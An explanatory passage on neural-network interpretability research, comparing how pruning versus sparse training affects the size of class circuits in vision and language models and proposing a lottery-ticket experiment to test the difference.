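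Recognising an alligator among 1,000 categories depends on many shapes and textures, so it is much harder than choosing between two quotation marks, which depends on one earlier symbol. This difference helps explain why the alligator circuit has thousands of nodes and the quotation-mark circuit has 12. It explains less about the effect of sparsity, because each study compared dense and sparse models on the same tasks.

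Zhang also removed a smaller share of the weights, at most 90 percent, compared with up to 99.9 percent for Gao and colleagues. At 90 percent sparsity, each unit in a large transformer still has dozens or hundreds of inputs. DeiT-III had already lost about 20 points of accuracy, so pruning it much further would probably destroy it. Gao and colleagues could go further because they widened their models while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, which leaves fewer connections per unit.

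Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. If a dense model spreads its evidence for alligators over thousands of nodes, deleting weights and training for two more epochs may leave that arrangement mostly in place. Zhang cites two other findings that fit this idea. Convolutional networks trained to have modular weights developed smaller class circuits, and so did pretrained language models after other researchers rewrote their weights as products of sparse matrices. The second method creates new units, which pruning cannot do, although it does not train a sparse model from the beginning.

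Neither study tested lottery tickets. Zhang's models were pruned after training and finetuned from their trained weights, without iterative pruning or rewinding. A ticket has more opportunity to reorganise, because its weights are reset to early values and it learns most of the task with its mask already in place. Unlike the language models of Gao and colleagues, however, it cannot swap connections during training, and its mask comes from denser networks. Frankle and Bau found no increase in interpretable units in their tickets, but their method could have missed a change in how units work together.

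Extracting and comparing class circuits from two networks with the same mask would test Zhang's hypothesis in the middle of this range. One network would be a rewound ticket, and the other would keep its trained weights and receive only finetuning. If learning under sparsity simplifies computation, the ticket's circuits should have fewer nodes. If they do not, simpler circuits may require a mask that can change during training, far fewer connections per unit, or both.
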